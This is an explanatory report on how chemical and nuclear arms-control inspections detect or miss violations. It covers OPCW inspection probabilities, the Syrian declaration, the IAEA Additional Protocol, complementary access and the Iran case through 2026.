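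Time helps, if the violation lasts. When the OPCW makes a fresh random draw each year at the same rate, the chance that one particular plant gets at least one visit in ten years is

1 − (1 − 137/4,441)^10 ≈ 27 percent.

At this rate, an OCPF waits an average of 32 years for an inspection, and its chance of being inspected within three years is about 9 percent. A state that needed three years to convert an OCPF could therefore expect to finish before any inspector arrived.

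The OPCW favours sites it hasn't yet visited, so their chance of inspection over ten years could be a little higher than in a purely random draw, up to about 31 percent if it never repeated a visit. The chance could also be higher for a plant whose declaration looks risky. In a country with 1,000 sites, though, the inspection cap would hold the average to about 18 percent.

All these figures assume that inspectors recognise a violation whenever they visit a plant where one is taking place. If they recognise only half, an illustrative guess, the ten-year chance of detection falls from 27 percent to 14 percent. More visits would make inspectors more likely to reach the right plant, but shorter notice and more sampling would make them more likely to detect a violation once there, and might be a better use of money than 31 extra visits.

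Schedule 2 sites are much more likely to be inspected. At the 2024 rate of 18 percent a year, a site has about an 87 percent chance of at least one inspection in ten years, again assuming random selection. British sites are inspected even more often, every three to four years on average.

### Challenge inspections and undeclared sites

A plant that a state has kept off its list isn't among the N sites in the formula, so its chance of a routine inspection is zero however many inspectors the OPCW employs.

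Under the treaty, a member state that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of any place in the accused state, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 of 41, vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request.

The timetable is fast by diplomatic standards. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. It must soon begin recording the vehicles that leave the site, while it and the inspectors agree on the boundary of the search area. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours, with a larger team than usual working around the clock.

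However, the 12 hours' notice covers only the time before the team reaches the country. The treaty then allows the state up to another 108 hours before it must let the inspectors inside the site. A state that used all of that time could have five days' warning before the search, the same as the minimum notice for an OCPF. Five days is too short to dismantle a large factory discreetly, but may be enough to remove documents, portable equipment or a few drums.

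By October 2025 no state had requested a challenge inspection, although the treaty had been in force for 28 years. The OPCW trains for them, and Britain and other members have held practice runs. States have probably held back partly because the accuser bears much of the risk. It may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared. The accused state might also respond with a request of its own.

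States also have gentler options. At Ukraine's request, OPCW experts have made technical assistance visits to collect and examine evidence. By March 2026 they had made three and confirmed that battlefield samples contained CS, a tear gas that the treaty forbids in warfare. Governments have also used the treaty's consultation procedure to exchange views on allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan. The OPCW's Director-General said that the organization had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action and could not act in such a case on its own initiative.

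These alternatives require either the host's consent or time. A challenge inspection is the treaty's only tool for searching an unwilling state's undeclared factory at short notice, and nobody knows how well it would work in a real dispute.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared a chemical arsenal. The OPCW and the United Nations oversaw the removal and destruction of more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and in January 2016 the OPCW confirmed that everything Syria had declared had been destroyed. By then a special team had spent almost two years trying to establish whether the declaration was complete.

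Syria's initial chemical weapons declaration was incomplete. After questions from an OPCW team, Bashar al-Assad's government amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites, work on six more chemical warfare agents, and a substantial quantity of munitions. The team listed 26 problems in all and had resolved seven by the end of 2024. The other 19 involved potentially large amounts of undeclared or unverified agents and weapons. The OPCW's fact-finding mission also identified 20 incidents in Syria in which someone had used or probably used chemical weapons, 14 of them with chlorine.

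Inspectors had unusually strong rights at two sites of the Syrian Scientific Studies and Research Centre, which they were supposed to inspect twice a year with access to every room. In November 2018 they detected a chemical there from a Schedule 2 group that includes nerve agent precursors. Six years later, on their eleventh round of inspections, they still had no explanation that would let them close the matter. Access and sampling let them detect a problem, but they needed Syrian records and witnesses to explain it.

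More than 100 locations may have had some part in Syria's chemical weapons programme, according to the OPCW Director-General's March 2026 statement. Between Assad's fall in December 2024 and that statement, inspectors visited 20 of them, interviewed experts from the old programme, and began to analyse more than 50,000 pages of documents. Syria might need to declare at least two of the sites they visited in 2025. Samples from one place contained a chemical warfare agent, and samples from another contained signs of nerve agent. Nineteen problems were still unresolved.

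Some evidence disappeared even though Syria was cooperating. In August 2025, experts from the former programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, which might count as chemical weapons. Inspectors had to wait for security to improve before visiting. When they arrived on January 27, 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the next day that someone had removed them on December 24 and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. The inspectors found parts there that may have come from the cylinders. Syria opened an investigation.

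Syria's foreign minister said the country corrected the declaration it had inherited in June 2026, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and hidden munitions (Xinhua, *وزير خارجية سوريا يعلن تدمير 42 قنبلة جوية كيميائية خلال أغسطس الماضي*, 2026). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). It was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014.

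The OPCW deserves some credit for never accepting Assad's declaration as complete, and the discoveries since his fall have supported its doubts. But correcting the declaration took more than ten years from the first questions and required a change of government. Syria was also easier to suspect than most states would be, since it had admitted to an arsenal and its forces were using chemical weapons in a war. Inspectors would have far less to start from with a state that had done neither.

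### Compliance, deterrence or weak detection?

The lack of uncertainties in 2024 could mean that states comply, that inspections deter violations, or that inspectors would miss them. The published results help narrow down these explanations but can't fully separate them.

Inspectors asked for better declarations after more than half of their visits, so they can clearly spot mistakes. But most of those mistakes were probably honest, and a team that finds an outdated address may still miss a forged production log. Sampling is a better test for deliberate concealment, but only six visits included it.

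The sampling formula also shows that a year of inspections without a detected violation rules out little. If 95 of the 4,441 OCPFs had been in violation, and inspectors had recognised every violation they saw, 137 random visits would still have had a 5 percent chance of missing all of them. There is no reason to think the real number is near 95, but confidence that it is low has to rest on other evidence, such as intelligence or the fact that most companies have nothing to gain from making weapons.

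Known and alleged violations offer some support for the view that commercial plants are mostly free of weapons work. Syria's weapons programme involved military bases and a state research centre. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin that chemists can make in a laboratory. Routine visits to large factories would be unlikely to catch such a small operation. These cases could mean that violators don't need commercial industry, or that inspections deter them from using it, because a government that expects inspectors at its factories has a reason to work elsewhere.

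Inspections fell by two-thirds during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, and sampling almost stopped. If states complied mainly because they feared inspection, some might have used this gap to cheat. Inspectors recorded no uncertainties in 2024, but this is weak evidence of compliance. A violator could have finished and cleaned up before inspectors returned, and most OCPFs have not been inspected since.

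The British guide describes deterrence as one purpose of inspections. Inspections plausibly deter violations at Schedule 2 sites, where a violation lasting ten years would probably coincide with a visit. This is harder to believe for OCPFs, where the same violation would have about a one in four chance of coinciding with a visit, and the plant would have five days to prepare. Most states probably comply because they don't want chemical weapons. If a few OCPFs were in violation, the inspection record could easily be as clean as it is now.

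## What nuclear-related activity must be declared when no nuclear material is present?

For two decades, nuclear inspection had a gap much like the one for idle chemical plants. IAEA inspectors counted uranium and plutonium, and a state could lawfully build most of an enrichment plant before telling them it existed. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol to close this gap. States that accept this supplementary agreement must also report some of the research, manufacturing and planning that come before any uranium arrives.

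### What ordinary safeguards cover

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Nuclear material means chiefly uranium, plutonium and thorium. The negotiators of the standard safeguards agreement focused on material because they saw getting it as the main hurdle to making a bomb, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written for the US Department of Energy. The history reports no significant diversion of material from declared stocks under these safeguards.

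Inspectors normally saw only agreed points inside declared facilities. States did not have to report making or trading nuclear equipment, or how much uranium ore concentrate they produced. The concentrate was not yet pure enough for full safeguards to apply. States had to submit a new facility's design only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but governments came to see this as confrontational and as requiring a compelling case.

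After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with extra powers from the UN Security Council found that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to ones they already visited. Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at the Tuwaitha research centre, but in other buildings there it had separated plutonium and tested uranium enrichment equipment.

Much of this violated Iraq's safeguards agreement because it involved hidden nuclear material. But other important parts of the programme broke no reporting rule. Iraqi workshops made magnet parts for one enrichment method and centrifuge rotors for another, which Iraq didn't have to report because they contained no nuclear material. Iraq was also well into building two large enrichment plants, at Ash Sharqat and Al Furat. Even if Iraq had followed the rules, the IAEA might have learned of these plants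 only six months before they could start operating.

### From Programme 93+2 to the Additional Protocol

The first reform, in February 1992, required no new treaty. The IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of member states that sets the agency's policy, called on states to report a new nuclear facility as soon as they decided to build it, and to send a preliminary design at least 180 days before construction began rather than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Germany and Canada wondered what information would be relevant so early, and India thought collecting it would cost more than it was worth.

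In November 1993 the IAEA's staff began a wider review called Programme 93+2, after its starting year and the two years they had to produce proposals. They separated the measures that existing agreements allowed from those that needed new legal powers. The second group became a draft protocol in 1996. A committee open to all member states revised the draft between July 1996 and April 1997, and the Board approved it as the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. Each state concludes its own protocol based on this model, and a state that never concludes one has only the older duties.

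The Chemical Weapons Convention, which states had just finished negotiating, influenced the review. The IAEA's advisory group on safeguards wanted to bring the Convention's greater openness into nuclear inspection. India objected that the Convention was still very new, and Mexico objected that it belonged to a different field.

### What Article 2 requires

Article 2 of the protocol lists what a state must declare. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol taking effect, and most updates are due by May 15 for the previous calendar year. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) give model entries from an imaginary country, Ruritania. Only the protocol is binding, but nearly all states that had filed by 2004 followed the guidelines.

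A state must describe research on the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of processes from uranium to waste, even if the research uses no nuclear material. The duty covers projects that the state funds, authorises, controls or commissions. Basic science is exempt. Under the guidelines, a state should report a borderline project if its success would have a direct application and that application would help develop part of the fuel cycle, such as enrichment, reactors or reprocessing (recovering plutonium and uranium from used fuel). A feasibility study or computer simulation can qualify.

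The state must also provide a map of each nuclear site and describe every building on it, including its size, its use and, if they aren't obvious, its contents. This requirement is a direct response to Tuwaitha. Ruritania's entry for its research centre has 26 lines, including the cafeteria, the visitor centre and four security gates. The power station's entry includes a power house with room for the extra turbines that a planned second reactor would need. An ordinary building description can therefore reveal spare capacity.

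The state draws the site's boundary, so it could leave a building out. The IAEA recommends that states explain any odd boundary. In the model declaration, for example, Ruritania explains that it has sold three former uranium research buildings to private companies. The IAEA can also ask about places outside the boundary that seem to serve the site, and the state must make "every reasonable effort" to answer.

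Annex I of the protocol lists 15 manufacturing and construction activities that a state must declare wherever they take place. Seven concern equipment for enriching uranium. Others include making nuclear-grade graphite, reactor control rods, and hot cells, which are shielded rooms where workers handle highly radioactive material by remote control. The state reports the address and "scale of operations" of each location.

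Annex II is a longer list of equipment and non-nuclear material whose exports a state must report. Reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter and state the quantity and where the buyer will use the goods. The importing state must confirm a delivery only if the IAEA asks. Export reports are valuable because they give the IAEA information about a country from a source other than its own government. Iraq had imported centrifuge parts and specialised power supplies, and the exporting countries had no duty to report the sales.

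A state declares the location, status and estimated yearly capacity of each uranium mine and ore-processing plant, along with total national production. A temporarily closed mine stays in the declaration, with its capacity. Ruritania lists one such mine at 40 tonnes a year. An idle chemical plant, by contrast, can drop out of the declarations.

Finally, the state must outline its plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years, including research, once the relevant authorities have approved them. The IAEA says this should include approved private plans. Other parts of Article 2 cover nuclear material itself, such as impure uranium, small exempted stocks and some radioactive waste.

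### A workshop that makes rotor tubes

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a thin-walled cylinder called a rotor tube. An enrichment plant needs many centrifuges, and a country can make and test them before it has any uranium. The table follows a made-up programme from its first research to the end of production. The duty to report a decision to build a plant comes from the 1992 change, and the other duties come from the protocol.

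| Step | What the state reports | When |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry funds rotor research | Project, location and aims | By May 15 of the next year |
| A private firm does the same research without state involvement | The same, if reasonable effort uncovers it | By May 15 of the next year |
| The government approves a long-term plan for enrichment | Outline of the plan | By May 15 of the next year |
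| The government decides to build the plant | Preliminary design information | As soon as it decides |
| A firm buys machine tools and strong metal | Nothing | Never |
| The firm makes rotor tubes | Address and scale of operations | By May 15 of the next year |
| The firm exports some tubes | Quantity, buyer's location and date | Within 60 days of the quarter's end |
| The firm stops making tubes | A last declaration that production has ended | By May 15 of the next year |

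If the firm made its first tube on January 2, 2027, the state would not have to declare the workshop until May 15, 2028, more than 16 months later. That delay is longer than the worst case for an unannounced run at a chemical plant. The IAEA might learn of the workshop sooner through the research and planning entries, but only if the programme was open from the start.

In Ruritania's model entry, the rotor workshop can make about 200 tubes and assembled centrifuges a year, and it made 20 in the period covered. The gap is a useful measure of latent capacity. If the 20 were a full year's output, making tubes for 1,000 centrifuges would take 50 years at that rate but five at full capacity.

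However, the guidelines let a state report either its capacity and how much of it was in use, or "just production". A cautious government could report that the workshop made 20 tubes and leave out its capacity of 200. The IAEA could ask for clarification or visit the workshop under complementary access to check the entry, but the declaration alone would not show how fast the workshop could expand production.

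Under the IAEA guidelines, a state need not declare a general ability to make Annex I items if it isn't making them. A company may own a machine that can form thin metal cylinders, a stock of suitable steel and staff who know how to use both. If the company makes only aircraft parts, the state has nothing to report. Rotor tubes are the only centrifuge parts Annex I covers, so a state also need not declare a firm that makes only centrifuge motors or bearings.

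Article 2 also does not require an inventory of finished tubes. The IAEA could add up production over the years, but it could not work out from the total how many tubes had broken, been installed in machines or been put in storage. A later agreement with Iran dealt with this problem in that country only, by putting its stored centrifuges under monitoring.

### What states refused to report

Several of these gaps were deliberate. In January 1992 the IAEA's staff proposed that states report their production and current stocks of sensitive nuclear equipment, by location, and let inspectors verify the reports. The United States opposed reporting production and stocks, and Canada opposed reporting production. Japan rejected the whole equipment proposal because it would require large changes to national law. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, asked governments what they would accept in return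 for confidence that the risk of proliferation was extremely small. By May the staff had dropped production and stocks, and in 1993 the Board settled for a voluntary reporting scheme.

The draft protocol again included a requirement to declare manufacturing, and states again weakened it. The second volume of the *Review* follows the argument draft by draft (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck 2010). The staff first asked for each location's capacity and its present and expected production. Brazil considered these figures sensitive, and Belgium thought capacity was important but that firms would be reluctant to release actual output. The United States replied that a large gap between capacity and output might point to undeclared work. Germany thought rough estimates would be enough to detect such a gap.

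The compromise was "scale of operations", which the committee never defined. Its members agreed only that the data need not be precise. Germany was probably right that an order of magnitude is enough to spot a suspicious workshop, but this works only if the state gives both figures, which the final wording doesn't clearly require.

The hardest argument was over equipment and materials that also have non-nuclear uses. The United States wanted Annex I to include equipment for separating lighter elements if it could be adapted to enrich uranium. Germany answered that governments could not be expected to recognise every non-nuclear technology that might be adapted. The committee also left out beryllium, boron-10 and tritium, which have both civilian and nuclear-weapon uses. Australia pointed out that a fairly competent first-time weapon maker could use tritium to boost a bomb. Too few states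 agreed, and the chairman could only encourage voluntary reports.

Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that neither annex contains dual-use items. That is true in the export-control sense of "dual-use", which covers general goods such as machine tools, but some Annex I items also have buyers outside the nuclear industry. Ruritania's graphite company sells all but about 10 tonnes of its nuclear-grade graphite for non-nuclear purposes, yet the model declaration includes it. During the talks, Australia and others resisted limiting the entry for heavy water, which some reactors use, to production "for nuclear reactor use". With that limit, a state that made heavy water but had no such reactor could have claimed it had nothing to report.

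Private industry was another obstacle. Germany explained that many companies and institutes did nuclear research without a licence or guidance from the state, so the government had no legal power to demand the information. It proposed requiring states to make only "every reasonable effort" to report private research, and the committee limited even this to enrichment, reprocessing and certain kinds of waste processing. Mexico warned that the wording could create loopholes. Britain and the chairman insisted that it meant a serious effort, but a state that reports nothing can still claim to have made one.

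States did reject one much larger loophole. Belgium and Algeria wanted to make the duty to report subject to national law. The IAEA's staff objected that a state could then pass laws to exempt itself from the protocol. Germany, which had first raised the idea, came to believe that countries should instead adapt their laws to the protocol.

### An earlier trigger than the chemical one

Annex I sets no minimum output, unlike the chemical rules, which have weight thresholds. A workshop that makes 20 rotor tubes has the same duty to declare as one that makes 20,000, even if neither has handled uranium. The annex's limits are technical, such as the purity of graphite or the thickness of shielding, so inspectors can check them by measurement without judging the owner's intent.

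Construction can also require a declaration, though it usually doesn't for a chemical plant. Ruritania declares a group of ten hot cells that a company is still building, with about two years of work planned.

The nuclear rules can give more warning because enrichment and reprocessing need specialised equipment that few other industries use. Negotiators could therefore list 15 activities without covering most of a country's factories. They were much less willing to include general-purpose equipment. For that equipment, the nuclear declarations miss unused capability, as the chemical ones do.

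## What does complementary access allow, and what has it found?

Complementary access gives the IAEA the right to check declarations of research and equipment-making by visiting places that its ordinary nuclear inspections don't cover, including some that the state has never declared. The IAEA's own staff decide when to request a visit, whereas a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention requires an accusation from another government. This difference probably helps explain why the IAEA has made well over a hundred complementary access visits in a year, while no state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

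### The three grounds for a visit

The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the model protocol, which allows access on three grounds. The first is to make sure that a place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Inspectors can use this ground without any prior suspicion anywhere on a nuclear site, and at declared mines, ore-processing plants and stores of exempted material. The second is to resolve an inconsistency in a declaration, or a question about whether it is correct and complete. Only this ground allows visits to a research laboratory or equipment maker outside a nuclear site, or to a place the state has not declared. The third is to confirm that the state has decommissioned an old facility.

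A decommissioning visit comes the closest of these to checking latent capacity. A facility counts as decommissioned only when its essential equipment has been removed or no longer works, so an idle enrichment plant with its centrifuges still in place would not qualify. But this ground for access applies only to places that used to handle nuclear material, so it does not cover a plant that has been built but never run.

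The protocol also forbids the IAEA from verifying declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so the agency may not check a declaration line by line or visit every workshop on a fixed schedule. This spares states a second system of routine inspections, but a false entry can go undetected for years if nothing else casts doubt on it.

If Ruritania's rotor workshop, which reports making 20 tubes a year, is outside a nuclear site, inspectors cannot visit just to check that figure. They first need a question, such as why a satellite photograph shows a new wing, or why a foreign supplier has reported selling the firm parts for far more centrifuges than that output implies. The protocol sets no standard for the question. The IAEA must give the state a chance to answer it before asking for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

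### Notice and permitted activities

Inspectors' rights are strongest on nuclear sites and weakest at places the state has not declared.

| Place | Ground | Minimum notice | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site | Absence of undeclared material or activities | 24 hours, or 2 during another inspection there | Look, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals | No alternative allowed |
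| Declared mines, ore plants and certain stores of material | Same | 24 hours | Look, take samples, measure radiation, count items, read records of the material | No alternative allowed |
| Decommissioned facility | Confirm its status | 24 hours, or 2 if it is on a site under inspection | Same as on a nuclear site | No alternative allowed |
| Declared research or manufacturing outside a site | Question or inconsistency | 24 hours | Look, take environmental samples, measure radiation, read production and shipping records | Every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
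| Any other place the IAEA names | Question or inconsistency | 24 hours | Take environmental samples, then look and measure radiation if the samples don't settle the matter | Every reasonable effort at a neighbouring place or by other means |

The two-hour notice rule applies when inspectors are already on a site for an ordinary inspection or to check a facility's design. In exceptional cases they can give even less notice. Two hours is too short to remove heavy equipment. By contrast, a chemical plant that makes unlisted chemicals gets five days' notice.

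The notice must be in writing and give the reasons for the visit and the planned activities. Visits take place during normal working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and the state's officials may accompany the inspectors as long as they don't delay them. A state could undermine short-notice visits by delaying visas, so the protocol requires it to issue multiple-entry visas, valid for at least a year, within a month of a request. The state may also ask for managed access to protect its secrets.

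At an undeclared place, the IAEA's basic right is to take environmental samples. Inspectors may formally look around only if the results don't settle the question, although in practice they see the inside of a building when they take samples there. Unlike at a declared manufacturer, they have no stated right to read production records. A state that says it cannot let them in may offer the building next door instead, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to satisfy them. The protocol doesn't define what would make a state unable to give access.

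Sampling at an undeclared place also requires the IAEA to know where to go. The protocol provides for wide-area environmental sampling, which would look for traces of nuclear work across a whole region, but the IAEA may not ask for this until its Board of Governors has approved the method and the arrangements for using it.

### What environmental samples can reveal

Environmental sampling works because converting uranium to gas, enriching it or machining the metal releases particles. These particles, many of them about a thousandth of a millimetre across, settle in cracks, on ledges and in ventilation ducts. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, seal the cloths in bags and send them to a laboratory. Analysts there pick out single uranium particles and measure their isotopes (forms of the element with different weights) in a mass spectrometer, which separates atoms by weight.

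A single particle can be enough to show whether uranium has been enriched or used in a reactor. A speck of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about 6 trillionths of a gram but contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. In natural uranium, roughly 90 million of those would be uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. A higher share means someone has enriched the uranium, while a lower share means the particle is probably waste from enrichment or fuel from a reactor. Uranium-236, which hardly exists in nature, shows that at least some of the uranium has been in a reactor.

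A state can repaint walls, dig up soil or demolish a building, but removing every particle is hard, so samples can reveal work that ended many years earlier. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 26 laboratories in 13 countries and the European Commission can analyse samples for the agency. Some are developing ways to date uranium particles. Uranium decays into other elements at a known rate, so the amount of those elements in a particle indicates when the uranium was last purified.

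Particles are limited evidence even of past work, because they don't show how much uranium was present and can arrive on shoes or second-hand equipment. When inspectors found highly enriched uranium particles in Iran in 2003, Iran said they had come in on imported centrifuge parts. The IAEA later found that the evidence largely supported this explanation.

A more basic limit is that sampling cannot detect capacity that has never handled uranium. Samples from a finished enrichment hall would be clean until the first uranium gas arrived, and samples from a workshop that had made a thousand rotor tubes would be clean too. These results would be accurate, but they would not show how soon the plant could start. To judge that, inspectors would have to recognise the equipment by sight. If the place were undeclared, the state could argue that the clean samples were enough to resolve the question,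 and the protocol doesn't say who decides whether they are.

### How the IAEA chooses where to go

From 2017 to 2019, complementary access made up 5 or 6 percent of the roughly 3,000 verifications the IAEA made in the field each year. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* counts 140 visits in 2017 and 183 in 2018, and its *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019* counts 149 in 2019. The visits averaged about one a year for each state with a protocol, although the IAEA does not have to spread them evenly. Most were probably to declared places, which the agency can visit without first having a question to resolve.

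The IAEA gets much of its information without visiting sites. In 2025 it acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, almost as many as the field verifications it carried out, and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Its analysts also study trade data and published sources for signs that a declaration is wrong or incomplete.

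IAEA analysts decide how much attention a state needs by mapping the routes by which it could acquire material for a bomb. A state might divert declared material, misuse a declared plant or build a secret one. The analysts estimate how long each route would take, given the state's industry, equipment and know-how, and sort the results into three groups: up to two years, two to five years, and five years or more. Short routes and those involving the most sensitive material receive the most inspection. To look for secret steps along a route, the IAEA relies mainly on complementary access and on analysis at headquarters.

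These estimates are close to breakout times. A state may lawfully own all the capacity that makes a route short, but the IAEA then watches it more closely. Chemical inspectors do something similar when they assess how easily a Schedule 2 plant could switch to weapons. The nuclear assessment is broader because it covers the whole country, including plants that don't yet exist. But analysts may not know about unreported general-purpose equipment, which could shorten a route most.

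Because visits are chosen this way, we also can't do the sort of calculation that was possible for randomly chosen chemical plants. The chance that complementary access will reach a secret workshop depends on whether anyone has noticed the workshop, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is.

### The broader conclusion

At the end of June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements also had an Additional Protocol in force. Guinea and Somalia joined them in 2026.

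If a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material, and a protocol, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. To do so, the agency must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities. Without a protocol, it usually draws a conclusion only about declared material.

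For 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both agreements, including Morocco for the first time. It was still evaluating whether 61 others had undeclared material or activities. The one remaining state received no conclusion, apparently because it still had an outdated agreement for countries with little nuclear material. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), a response to the IAEA's annual safeguards report, reports that for 2025, 75 states had the broader conclusion and 63 were still under evaluation.

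A state can fail to receive the broader conclusion without being under suspicion. Ukraine again went without it in 2025 because conditions beyond its control prevented inspectors from verifying some of its declared material, although the IAEA found nothing there to cause concern. Rasheed (2026) explains in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* that the conclusion allows the IAEA to combine and streamline its inspections in the United Arab Emirates, which has now received it four years running.

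The broader conclusion is the strongest assurance the IAEA gives, but it covers a state's nuclear material and activities, not how quickly the state could build a bomb. Japan has received it for years while owning enrichment and reprocessing plants and tonnes of separated plutonium, so its breakout time could be much shorter than that of a country still under evaluation.

### Iran from 2018 to 2026

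Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until February 2006. It started applying the protocol again in January 2016 under the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran never ratified the protocol, so the IAEA's access depended on Iran's willingness to keep applying it.

In 2018 Israeli agents took an archive of documents about Iran's past nuclear work from a warehouse in Tehran. That September, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran had a secret atomic warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran. IAEA inspectors took samples there in early 2019.

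In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two more undeclared places, near Varamin and Marivan, under a procedure designed for 24 hours' notice. Iran refused, arguing that claims from foreign intelligence services did not oblige it to consider such requests. In June the Board of Governors called on Iran to cooperate. Iran agreed in late August, about seven months after the request, and inspectors had taken samples at both places by the end of September.

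Inspectors found man-made uranium particles at all three places. In his June 2025 *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Rafael Grossi said that Iran had either not answered the agency's questions about them or given answers that were not technically credible. He said Iran had also tried to sanitise the locations. The IAEA concluded that the three places, and possibly others, had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. It could not tell whether that material was still outside safeguards.

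By then complementary access in Iran had long since ended. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021 and has not updated its declarations since. At the same time it stopped sending early designs of new nuclear facilities, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that make centrifuge parts and assemble and test the machines. As a result, inspectors lack some of the most important facts about Iran's latent capacity. The IAEA cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has or whether it is still making them, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

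The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement on June 12, 2025, citing Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on June 22. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA met in Cairo in September and agreed on new inspection procedures, but Iran cancelled that agreement on November 20, the day the Board passed another resolution against Iran.

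Some ordinary inspections did resume. According to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*, by late February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into each undamaged nuclear facility at least once since the June 2025 attacks. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, and inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September 2026.

The interim peace accord that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026 did not settle whether Iran would admit inspectors. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi said that complying with the accord would require inspections, but two days earlier Iran's deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to admit inspectors (Kelly 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

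Iran has still not admitted inspectors to the bombed sites. The IAEA cannot verify what happened to an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, which Grossi has said could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. The agency also does not know exactly where to find an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran first told it about in June 2025. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors were due at the plant on the day the attacks began and do not know whether it contains nuclear material. Under the early-design rule, Iran should have told the IAEA about the plant when it decided to build it.

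Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities, but that it would resume its obligations when conditions allowed. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a Board meeting that month. In *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), the Iranian state outlet Press TV reports that Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran confuses cause and effect. The bombing helps to explain why Iran has kept inspectors out since 2025, but not why it ended complementary access more than four years earlier.

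### Can the protocol reach undeclared sites?

In Iran, IAEA inspectors used complementary access to visit three places that the country had not declared, on the agency's own authority, and found traces of work that had ended more than 15 years before. Routine inspections would not have taken them there. The particles they found also gave the IAEA physical evidence of its own, so its case did not rest only on documents from one of Iran's enemies.

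However, the IAEA needed to know where to look. Israel had publicly named Turquzabad before inspectors took samples there. In 2026 the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, which suggests that such information is hard to get even about one of the most closely watched countries in the world. If a lead comes from a rival's intelligence service, the inspected state can dismiss it as fabricated, as Iran did. But an agency that ignored such leads would find far fewer secret sites.

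Complementary access depends on the state's consent as much as on the lead. The IAEA cannot force its way in, so a state must first accept a protocol and then keep admitting inspectors when they ask, for as long as anyone needs the assurance. North Korea admits no inspectors, so the agency monitors it from outside. It has identified undeclared enrichment plants at Kangson and Yongbyon, and in 2025 it was monitoring a new building at Yongbyon with dimensions and features similar to those of the Kangson plant. Outside observation can suggest that a building is suitable for centrifuges, but it can't confirm how many are inside. Syria offered the IAEA immediate and unrestricted access to sites linked to its past nuclear work only in June 2025, after Assad had fallen.

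Even a successful visit may come too late to serve as a warning. The Iranian programme ended in the early 2000s, inspectors took their samples in 2019 and 2020, and the IAEA published its overall conclusion in 2025. Findings that arrive this late can correct the historical record, but they can't help stop a state that could break out within months.

A refusal of access can give earlier warning than a laboratory result. Iran's refusal in January 2020 led to a Board resolution within five months, before inspectors had taken any samples at Varamin or Marivan. But other governments could not tell from the refusal alone whether Iran was protecting an active weapons programme or hiding the remains of an old one.

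## What did Open Skies flights reveal about capacity on the ground?

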